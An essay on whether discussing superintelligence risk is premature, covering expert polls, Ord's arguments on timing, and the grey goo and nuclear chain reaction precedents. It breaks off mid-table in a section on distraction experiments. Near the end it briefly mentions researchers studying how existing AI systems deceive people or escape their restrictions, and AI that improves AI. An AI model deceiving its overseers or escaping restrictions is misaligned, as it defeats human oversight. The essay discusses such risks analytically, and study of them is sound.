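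The third premise is true of only some work. Baum (2016) points out that engineers already need ways to stop a machine from causing harm as a side effect of its task. A military drone that targets terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a future superintelligence that trades shares should not attack people to improve its returns. Methods developed for the drone might not work on the superintelligence, but they would be useful anyway.

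None of the three defends the fourth premise at any length, and the Mars comparison makes it look more plausible than it is. Overcrowding builds up over generations, so the colonists would see it coming and could respond gradually. If an intelligence explosion is possible, people might not get that much warning with AI.

### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed experts through the main American association of AI researchers (AAAI). The association sent an anonymous survey for him to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for major contributions, usually spanning at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied.

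The survey began with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition covers wisdom and skill with people as well as creativity in science. Its only question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | Until March 2026 |
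| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | March 2026 to March 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | After March 2041 |
| Never | 25% | 20 | – |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He published the poll results in MIT Technology Review in September 2016, under a headline that said experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

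In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell object that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. They note that Russell himself took part and chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni had in effect counted him as unconcerned, though he is one of the best-known people to warn about the danger. They add that the same data would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

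Bostrom had asked about harm in an earlier survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 replied, so this is weak evidence too.

They mainly argue that a distant danger can still deserve attention now. By Etzioni's reasoning, they write, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom's book explicitly doesn't assume a breakthrough is close. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made a similar case. Its two writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but they thought making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination.

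Etzioni answered that he had at least offered data, and that time would settle the many details on which he and his critics differed. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell takes up the Mars comparison and suggests that a better one would be preparing to send the whole human race to Mars without working out how anyone would get air, water and food there. He also asks whether people would call it too soon to worry if astronomers discovered a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069.

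The first comparison is the better one. Companies are already spending heavily to build superintelligence, whereas nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. An asteroid has a known path and date, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about AI.

The blog Slate Star Codex reports another survey, which asked AI researchers how valuable it was to work now on the danger of badly chosen goals, compared with other problems in the field. About 63% said less or much less valuable, 28% said equally valuable, and about 8% said more valuable. Most AI researchers therefore probably thought the debate was premature, which Etzioni's poll couldn't show.

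In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers directly about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of those who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, objected that this way of asking promotes the idea that AI is such a threat. He may be right that the wording affects the numbers, but a survey can't show whether experts are worried unless it asks about danger.

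### The answers ten years later

None of the Fellows expected a superintelligence within ten years, and nobody had built one when that period ended in March 2026. Several forecasting groups now agree with the six Fellows who chose 10 to 25 years. The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled this year does not expect even a somewhat lower level of ability until the late 2040s, which would fit the majority's answer.

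The sceptics' reasons have held up less well than their predicted dates. Etzioni had used a science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds to measure the state of AI. He offered a prize for a program that could pass it, and Inverse reports that no team scored above 60%, even though the contest used only the multiple-choice questions. Three years later, a program from his institute scored over 90% on questions of this kind.

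Language models now translate very well between English and Chinese, which was Ng's example. They trained on vastly more text than any person could read, which fits Ng's view that people learn differently from machines. But that difference didn't stop machines from becoming good translators, so it is a weaker reason than it seemed in 2015 to think that human-level AI needs very different algorithms.

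Floridi offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a well-known Turing-test contest before July 2018. No program ever did. But in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and a program at the same time, and the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like a human. Floridi wouldn't regard this as evidence of intelligence. In *Ultraintelligent Machines* he argues that today's technology has no more intelligence than an abacus, and that adding zeros always gives zero. That may be true of understanding, but the 2016 poll was about performance.

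Of the arguments that the debate is premature, Brooks's warning that success at one task is an unreliable guide to success at others has held up best. Models that can prove famous theorems still misread simple pictures.

These changes make it harder to be confident that superintelligence is centuries away, because several of the reasons people gave for that confidence have failed. They don't prove that superintelligence is near, since a machine can pass every test that looked difficult in 2016 and still face obstacles that nobody has thought of.

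### When early work is worth doing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asks when people should do different kinds of work on a distant danger. He begins with a reason to wait, nearsightedness. Somebody who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that the real danger was elsewhere, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that new tools have made the work easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

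This is close to Ng's view, from a person who takes the danger very seriously. But Ord limits it to research on specific solutions. He thinks it better to do some other kinds of work early:

- **Setting a direction:** a movement that is going the wrong way loses less if it changes course sooner.
- **Improving skills and organisations:** people who learn something early can use it for longer.
- **Growth:** an hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later.

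Money, political influence and trained people also keep much of their value whatever form AI takes. Ord guessed that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. Public debate is largely this kind of work, because it helps people find out whether a danger is credible and what to do about it. So Ng could have been right not to start technical research in 2015 but still wrong to dismiss the discussion.

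Ord's remaining reason for starting early is that some work has to be done in sequence, which he calls serial depth. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If safety research is like this, hiring more people at the last minute won't help. Ord was least sure about this point, because examples from business suggest that a head start of a couple of years is usually enough.

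### Preparing for an unlikely early arrival

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added an argument for doing some specific research early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) compares work that would help if human-level AI came within 20 years with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. Later arrival was more likely, but many people would have time to prepare for it, while only those already working on the problem could prepare for an early one.

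He assumes that each doubling of the work on a problem adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra person is worth ten times as much in the smaller group. He asked researchers at the institute for rough estimates and used the middle ones:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival.
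- Work aimed at early arrival was 1.5 times as well targeted, because people could see more clearly what would be useful.
- The later problem would receive ten times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a little extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much as the same work on the later one. In a second model, work done today attracts more work in future, which favours the later case. The ratio fell to 0.66, so a little extra work on the later case was worth about one and a half times as much as on the early one.

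These figures are very uncertain. The first model's answer ranges from about 0.12, using the lowest estimate anyone gave for each quantity, to about 150, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt concludes only that both cases deserve attention and that people were perhaps neglecting the early one. They had a reason to neglect it, because anyone who prepares for something with a 1% chance will almost always look foolish.

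His "early" period runs until 2035, and several forecasting groups now expect superhuman AI well before then. If they are right, the most useful work will have been the work that seemed hardest to justify in 2015.

### A problem that takes 15 years

Suppose that making a superintelligence safe takes 15 years of research, in which each year's work depends on the results of the year before. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will arrive within 15 years, and that the chance is the same every year, about 0.7%. The table shows how likely the research is to finish too late.

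| Research starts | Research finishes | Chance that superintelligence arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 15 | 10% |
| In 5 years | Year 20 | 13% |
| In 10 years | Year 25 | 16% |
| In 15 years | Year 30 | 19% |

Starting now doesn't remove the 10% risk, because the research will still be unfinished if superintelligence arrives within 15 years, although partial results might help. An early start avoids the additional risk of roughly 0.6 percentage points for each year of delay.

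Early research may also turn out to be useless, as Ord and Ng describe. Suppose there is an even chance that the first ten years of work are wasted and the researchers have to start again in year 10. The chance of finishing too late is then halfway between 10% and 16%, or 13%, which is still lower than the 16% chance if they wait ten years. The possibility of waste therefore doesn't make waiting safer, but it is a reason to compare the cost of the research with its benefit, and it may mean that the money would do more good elsewhere.

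Waiting for clear signs would be much worse. If the research takes fifteen years and people start only when superintelligence is obviously five years away, they will finish ten years late. Waiting is safe only if the warning period is at least as long as the research takes, and that period could be short even if superintelligence is very distant today.

A person with these beliefs would not expect superintelligence soon, because at 0.7% a year the chance of its arrival reaches 50% only after about 99 years. In Etzioni's poll, this person would have chosen "more than 25 years", as most of the Fellows did. The poll therefore doesn't show whether the Fellows thought early work was worthwhile, because that depends on the small chance of early arrival, which they had no way to report.

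The example depends heavily on the work taking 15 years. If 15 people could do the same work in one year, there would be little reason to start now. AI may also speed up safety research, which is a better argument for waiting than any that Ng had in 2015. But the same AI would speed up the research that leads to superintelligence, bringing the deadline closer. Researchers would also still have to judge the AI's safety work, which is difficult if they know little about the subject.

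### Newport's Tyrannosaurus

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, made the most forceful recent version of the argument in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* in late 2025. He imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on how to build fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why anyone thought such cloning was close, and would laugh if the speaker had no specific answer. Newport thinks people who warn about superintelligence are in the same position. When pressed, he says, they claim only that a slightly superhuman AI would build a better one, and so on.

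Newport asks people who worry about superintelligence to first show that it is close. He doesn't need to know when it will arrive, so his argument avoids the weakness in Brooks's.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, replied in a comment below the article. He agrees with Newport that language models won't lead to superintelligence and that it isn't five years away. But if Newport thinks superintelligence is impossible, or almost certainly more than 20 years off, Byrnes wants him to say so and defend that view. If Newport thinks it may come within 20 years, Byrnes argues that discussing it makes sense, since people routinely plan that far ahead for pensions and roads.

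Byrnes also changes the dinosaur story so that tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus. Optimists expect one in five years and sceptics in 15, and some founders of the field warn that it could kill everyone. In that case, Byrnes argues, people certainly should give talks about fences.

Another reader objected that expert predictions are often wrong. Self-driving cars didn't take over in the 2020s as many expected, and fusion power always seems to be 15 years away. This is a good reason to doubt Byrnes's estimate of about a 50% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, but his argument doesn't need a figure that high. He points out that nobody waits for proof that a heater will set fire to the curtains before moving it, and the worked example shows that a 10% chance can be enough. He still needs some evidence that the chance isn't tiny, because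 otherwise the same argument would justify planning for Floridi's butterfly.

Newport's evidence is also dated. He wrote that the best coding models had trouble producing anything much more advanced than simple demonstrations, and that nobody knew how to make AI capable of building better AI. Models can now do some research tasks that take people several hours, and METR has estimated that progress at Anthropic has sped up, mostly because of AI. This is evidence for the first steps of the process he dismissed, but it doesn't show that the process leads to superintelligence.

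### What the early sceptics think now

Newport hasn't changed his mind about the technology. Around September 2026, he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that we have no idea how to build superintelligent machines and don't even know whether they are possible. One reader replied that AI had gone from about 2% on ARC-AGI-3 to solving it within the year. Another answered that such tests are too self-contained to measure intelligence.

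However, Newport has started to call for outside intervention in the companies. He attributes the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's obsession with superintelligence, which he thinks makes its staff careless about the damage they do in pursuing it. He expects more trouble of this kind, but not extinction. Even if he is right, superintelligence is worth discussing, at least to understand why the companies take such risks.

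Ng still held his position in 2019, when he said in Stanford News' *Stanford’s Robot Makers* that general intelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he called talk of extinction vastly exaggerated. In 2025 Brooks predicted that investors would lose a lot of money on humanoid robots over the next 15 years, a much narrower claim than the one about warp drives.

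Yann LeCun's position was always more moderate. A commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI") summarises a talk in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near and that people should discuss the danger but not act on it yet. He agreed that there would be important problems once it was near. He has since helped write the 2026 paper that recommends Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a goal for AI research. Byrnes names him among the critics of language models who think superintelligence could plausibly arrive within 20 years, which is already near for a problem that takes 15 years to solve.

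## Two precedents: self-replicating nanomachines and the nuclear chain reaction

People have worried about other technologies before anyone could build them, and some of those cases are old enough to judge. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler warned of microscopic machines that might multiply until they consumed all life on Earth. Forty years later, nobody has built one. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and twelve years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Both men imagined runaway growth, as do people who expect an intelligence explosion.

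### How grey goo spread

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* describes "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom. An assembler could also build a copy of itself. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to build, one assembler would become about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. With enough material and energy, the assemblers would outweigh the Earth within two days. Drexler called this danger "grey goo".

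The danger of self-replicating nanomachines was a small part of a mostly hopeful book, but it was the part people remembered. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) was about swarms of hostile nanomachines. In 2003 the Prince of Wales expressed concern about nanotechnology, which led to what Physics World calls "banner headlines" about robots turning the planet into goo. The Prince later wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and didn't believe in the danger.

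A few weeks after the headlines, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at one of their workshops thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some were more concerned that nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already using, might harm people's health. The final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), called for immediate research on this risk and discussed grey goo in an appendix. Semiconductor Digest's *Latest UK findings call for caution, regulation, research* quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no evidence" that anyone would develop self-replicating machines "in the foreseeable future".

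Drexler had revised his view by then. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explains that factories could make things molecule by molecule more simply and efficiently without self-replicating machines. Although he had started the fear of grey goo, he now made the distraction argument himself, complaining that this fear had hampered public debate and diverted attention from serious issues. According to University of Toronto Magazine, he and his co-author Chris Phoenix also argued that natural materials are too chemically varied for one kind of machine to feed on all of them. They still thought that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators, but said that nobody could build one with the tools of the time.

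The scare may have accidentally done some good, because the inquiry that followed looked mainly at existing hazards. But scientists were already concerned about nanoparticles, and the government might have ordered a study anyway.

### Nordmann's criticism

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that much of the ethical debate about nanotechnology had the same fault as the grey goo scare. He mainly criticised debate about the ethics of human enhancements such as brain implants and extreme longevity. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a meeting on that subject, reports that he began by saying he wasn't really in favour of studying it at all.

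In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects to arguments that begin with an "if" about something that might become possible, then drop the uncertainty and conclude that a consequence needs attention now. For example, it is reasonable to ask whether withholding a treatment that stops ageing would be murder if one existed. Some enthusiasts already treat anyone who doubts such research as complicit in murder, even though there is no such treatment.

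Nordmann adds that ethical concern is a scarce resource. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) complain that ethicists discussed thought-reading devices at the expense of less dramatic but more important developments. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it.

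Nordmann accuses Bostrom of the same mistake about AI. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann replies that failing to rule something out is a poor reason to take it seriously. He is right that it doesn't make human-level AI likely, but Bostrom was only asking people to consider it. That request looks more reasonable now that several forecasting groups expect superhuman AI well before 2050.

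Another of Nordmann's examples can now be checked. Patients spelling out words through a brain-computer link had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, they might communicate at nearly the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought no existing trend led there. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that let patients who had lost their speech produce 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but closer than Nordmann expected. He was right, however, that the devices wouldn't read thoughts, since they detect the brain's attempts to move the muscles used in speaking.

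### Replies to Nordmann

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists should put their effort where it produces the most value, even if that requires speculation. In her view, this can mean preparing for something very unlikely, if it would be bad enough. If ethicists avoided speculation, she argued, they would have to give up some of their most important work, and scientific progress would have no ethical guidance.

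Suppose a present harm affects 1,000 people and a year of work would spare 1% of them, or ten people. Suppose also that a speculative harm has a 1% chance of affecting ten million people, which is 100,000 on average. If a year of work would spare 1% of those, it would spare 1,000 people on average, a hundred times as many as the same year spent on the present harm. But if people understand the speculative harm so poorly that a year of work would spare only one in 100,000, it would spare one person on average. Roache's principle therefore doesn't automatically favour the biggest dangers, and Nordmann's criticism is strongest when early work would accomplish almost nothing.

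Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who studies how societies assess new technology, defends speculation, though he agrees that it is a poor basis for applied ethics, which is supposed to help people decide what to do. He argues that somebody first has to work out what a vision of the future assumes and how well the evidence supports it, and he calls this work exploratory philosophy. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation also raises questions and values that people would otherwise overlook.

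Despite these replies, Nordmann is still right that people who reason from an "if" to a "then" should keep track of how likely the "if" is and consider what else the same attention could achieve. But his criticism doesn't justify a general rule against speculative ethics, and even he allows scrutiny of visions that already guide funded research. Superintelligence now meets that condition, because companies are raising money to build it.

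### Moonshine and the chain reaction

A rule against speculative warnings would also have excluded Szilárd's. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk on turning one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal Nature, includes a warning to anyone who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine".

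People often cite Rutherford's remark as an example of expert error. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, argues that it was reasonable in context. He was discussing reactions that physicists caused by firing protons at atoms with a new accelerator, which was a hopelessly inefficient way to get energy. The report in Nature also predicted that the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, would become a very powerful research tool.

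Szilárd had recently fled from Germany to London. By his own account, he read about the talk in a newspaper, and soon afterwards, while crossing a street, he thought of a way to prove Rutherford wrong. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would release four, and so on. The arithmetic is the same as in Drexler's example, and about 80 doublings would be enough to split all of the roughly 2.5 × 10^24 atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

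When Szilárd filed a patent in 1934, nobody knew of an element that behaved like this. The War Office turned down his request to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to do so in 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016).

Katja Grace, who studied the case for MIRI, asked the historian Alex Wellerstein what the patent was for. He thinks Szilárd wanted to get the British authorities interested enough to pay for research. He also explains in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the patent's claim was conditional. If some reaction took in one neutron and gave out more than one, it could release a great deal of energy. This "if" was as uncertain as many that Nordmann complains about. The reactions Szilárd had in mind wouldn't have worked, and Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary".

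In 1935 Szilárd proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, quotes his prediction that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists were unimpressed and thought his chain reaction was unworkable. They were right about the versions he was then considering.

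### The attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. Szilárd, who had moved to New York, immediately saw that this might be the reaction he needed. He asked the physicist Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about it, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilárd took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

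A chain reaction would be possible only if each fission released more than one neutron on average. Szilárd and Fermi's groups found in March 1939 that each fission released about two. They agreed to delay publication, and leading physicists in Britain supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that anyone could keep the secret.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy in science, and the group doubted that everyone would keep an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees. They also feared losing credit and funding if others published first. A mistaken American press release had made it look as though the news was already out. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5. Weart concludes that the publication set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps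 in the Soviet Union.

Szilárd had more success in 1940. Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish this, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague asked as well. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave up on it for heavy water, which they never got enough of. In the summer of 1940, Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee held back the sensitive ones.

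### Whether his foresight mattered

MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes Grace's main conclusions. Szilárd made several correct and important predictions, but his patent neither kept the technology secret nor got the military interested. His later secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat, but this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

The letter that Szilárd and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a government committee, but Grace found no sign that the committee caused American work to speed up later. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later without the letter. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes a more important event. British scientists sent the Americans their latest results on the bomb, but the committee's head filed the report away without showing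 it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had answered, and helped to persuade the Americans to take the bomb seriously. Once the Americans had fully committed, they spent over a hundred times as much in three years as they had in the previous three.

Weart thinks the secret about carbon could conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but Ord notes that the German project also seems to have missed the idea of using fast neutrons, without which a uranium bomb would fizzle.

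Szilárd's early start on the physics gained him surprisingly little. After the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. But Szilárd was ready to organise people at once. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, because it got physicists used to reviewing papers for security, which developed into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. This fits Ord's earlier argument for organising people early.

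Szilárd's foresight also led him to work toward the bomb, because he wanted the Allies to have it before Germany. He helped Fermi build the first nuclear reactor. In 1945 he petitioned against using the bomb on Japan, partly because he feared an arms race.

### Four criteria

In 1934 Szilárd's warning would have sounded about as strange as Drexler's did later. How strange a warning sounds is a poor guide to whether it deserves attention, so the table compares the two cases by whether the physics was known, whether a mechanism was specified, and what actions were available at the time and at what cost.

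| Criterion | Grey goo, 2004 | Chain reaction, 1934 | Chain reaction, spring 1939 | Superintelligence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Experts disagreed | No known obstacle | Allowed it | No known obstacle |
| Mechanism | An outline only | No suitable reaction known | Fission of uranium | A candidate: AI that improves AI |
| Useful actions | Few | Few | Withholding results | Safety research, tests, limits on training |
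| Cost of acting | Public attention | One man's time | Delayed papers and lost credit | Low for research, high for a ban |

Known physics rules out very little, and Nordmann warns against assuming that engineers can build whatever it allows. Bacteria show that microscopic things can copy themselves, but they didn't help anyone build an assembler. Human brains similarly show that matter can be intelligent, but they don't show how to build something more intelligent.

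A specified mechanism is much better evidence. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, criticizes Bostrom for describing how a superintelligence might take over the world but not how it would come to exist. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom's book has a chapter on possible routes. But none of them was a working method in 2014, so AI was then roughly where the chain reaction had been in 1934. By 2026 AI was doing some AI research, and METR had measured faster progress at Anthropic.

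The position now is more like that of early 1939, when physicists had a mechanism for a chain reaction but didn't yet know whether fission released more than one neutron. The equivalent question for an intelligence explosion is whether r, the return on research into AI software, is above 1. The physicists had a rough answer within months because the number of neutrons is a constant of nature. Estimates of r still fall on both sides of 1, and r may change as research continues.

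Neither number is conclusive. Even after the neutron measurements, Fermi and Joliot thought a bomb was unlikely for many years. This was reasonable, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating enough of the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs. Conversely, a low r wouldn't rule out superintelligence.

People can do more about superintelligence now than Szilárd could do about the bomb in 1934. He didn't know which experiments were dangerous, whereas researchers can already study how existing AI systems deceive people or escape their restrictions. But an agreement to hold back would be harder to reach now. Szilárd needed only a few laboratories to cooperate, and one refusal defeated his plan. A pause in AI development would need competing companies and governments to agree, and any of them could refuse for Joliot's reasons.

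The more a precaution requires people to give up, the more evidence they should demand before taking it. Szilárd's early efforts required so little that they were reasonable even if the chain reaction was unlikely. Secrecy required more, and in 1939 or 1940 he suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing. Discussing superintelligence and studying how to control it cost little compared with what companies spend trying to build it. A permanent ban could deprive people of new medicines and other benefits, so it needs much stronger evidence. Nordmann's criticism applies best to arguments that go straight from "it might happen" to the response that requires the greatest sacrifice.

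Superintelligence meets these criteria better than grey goo ever did, mainly because researchers can test a candidate mechanism for it. That is a good reason to take it more seriously, though it doesn't show how likely superintelligence is.

### A biased sample

The two precedents don't show how often such warnings come true. People remember Szilárd because he was right and grey goo because it was in the newspapers, but they forget most warnings about machines that nobody ever built. Suppose that 200 people issue such warnings and two of them are right. If people remember only those two and the two most famous failures, warnings will seem to come true half the time, when the real figure is 1%. The bias can also work the other way, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster may look like a false alarm afterwards.

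AI Impacts looked for past efforts that resembled early work on AI risk, in which people acted about 15 years ahead of a new kind of danger that few respected scientists worried about. All four entries on its list concern nuclear weapons. Three are things Szilárd did, and the other is a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. A list like this can't show whether such efforts are rare or usually fail, which is what AI Impacts wanted to know.

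The surviving stories also become neater in retelling. Wellerstein says the patent looks visionary only if one ignores its wrong and confused parts, and that popular histories exaggerate the effect of Einstein's letter. A fairer test would start with warnings written before anyone knew the outcome, such as all those in a few science magazines from 1930, and count how many came true and how many led anyone to do something useful.

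## Two experiments on whether talking about AI catastrophe does harm

Drexler came to think that the fear of grey goo diverted attention from serious issues, and many critics now say the same about the fear of superintelligence. This argument could hold even if the warnings were correct. Political scientists have tested whether alarming headlines make people care less about the harm that AI already does. AI researchers have tested whether AI systems learn to misbehave from text about AI that misbehaves.

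### The distraction argument

Baum quotes an early version of the argument from 2016, when Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The argument spread in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI famous and leading researchers and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

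Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published that June, argues that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argues that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue from scarcity, much as Nordmann did. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers and funders also have to set priorities. Society spends little on deflecting asteroids, they point out, because a large impact is unlikely and the money would come from more pressing problems. Rules for distant dangers can also get in the way of rules for present ones. A limit on publishing AI models might help prevent a runaway system,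 but it could also make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies. Richards and colleagues object to making research on extinction a global priority, but they don't want it to stop.

O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, gives examples from Washington. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House that year applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did little about products already on sale. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to Congress, he proposed licences for future systems and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also worries that fear of superintelligence moves decisions into national security meetings, where civil rights groups are not represented.

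O'Sullivan makes the most sweeping version of this argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025. He contrasts a theoretical superintelligence with Amazon warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm already dictates. He argues that President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its strictest duties on very large models, that Britain set up a taskforce for extreme risks, and that even the European Union's AI Act devotes a section to such risks.

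These writers describe several kinds of distraction. The public might worry less about biased software, foundations might stop paying for research on it, and legislators might never address it. Evidence about one of these doesn't settle whether the others happen.

### Checking the premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the argument in two premises:

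1. Talk of existential risk, which they take to mean the risk of human extinction, increases hype and investment. It helps technology executives to dominate policy debates, and it leads both companies and politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

For each effect in the first premise, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They accept that executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in their own industries' policy debates even though they usually played down the dangers of their products. Wealth and power explain this prominence better than talk of extinction does. Companies also respond to present problems when their reputation is at stake, as Google did in 2024 when it took an image generator offline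 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on politicians comes from California, where Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, and from Biden's order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. They reject the second premise because attention isn't always a fixed quantity, though they accept there may be some trade-offs.

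Their objection about causes is good, since none of the critics shows that legislators would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Their examples are less convincing, because a company that fixes an embarrassing product may still lobby Congress to focus elsewhere, and Altman's testimony suggests that at least one executive did. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

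The situation in California has changed since they wrote. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and two weeks later he signed another to protect children and suicidal users from companion chatbots. The legislature dealt with both kinds of danger in the same session, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the distraction argument.

### Headlines shown to 10,800 people

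The best direct test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, and nobody took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

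Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read the existential-risk headlines differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
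|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
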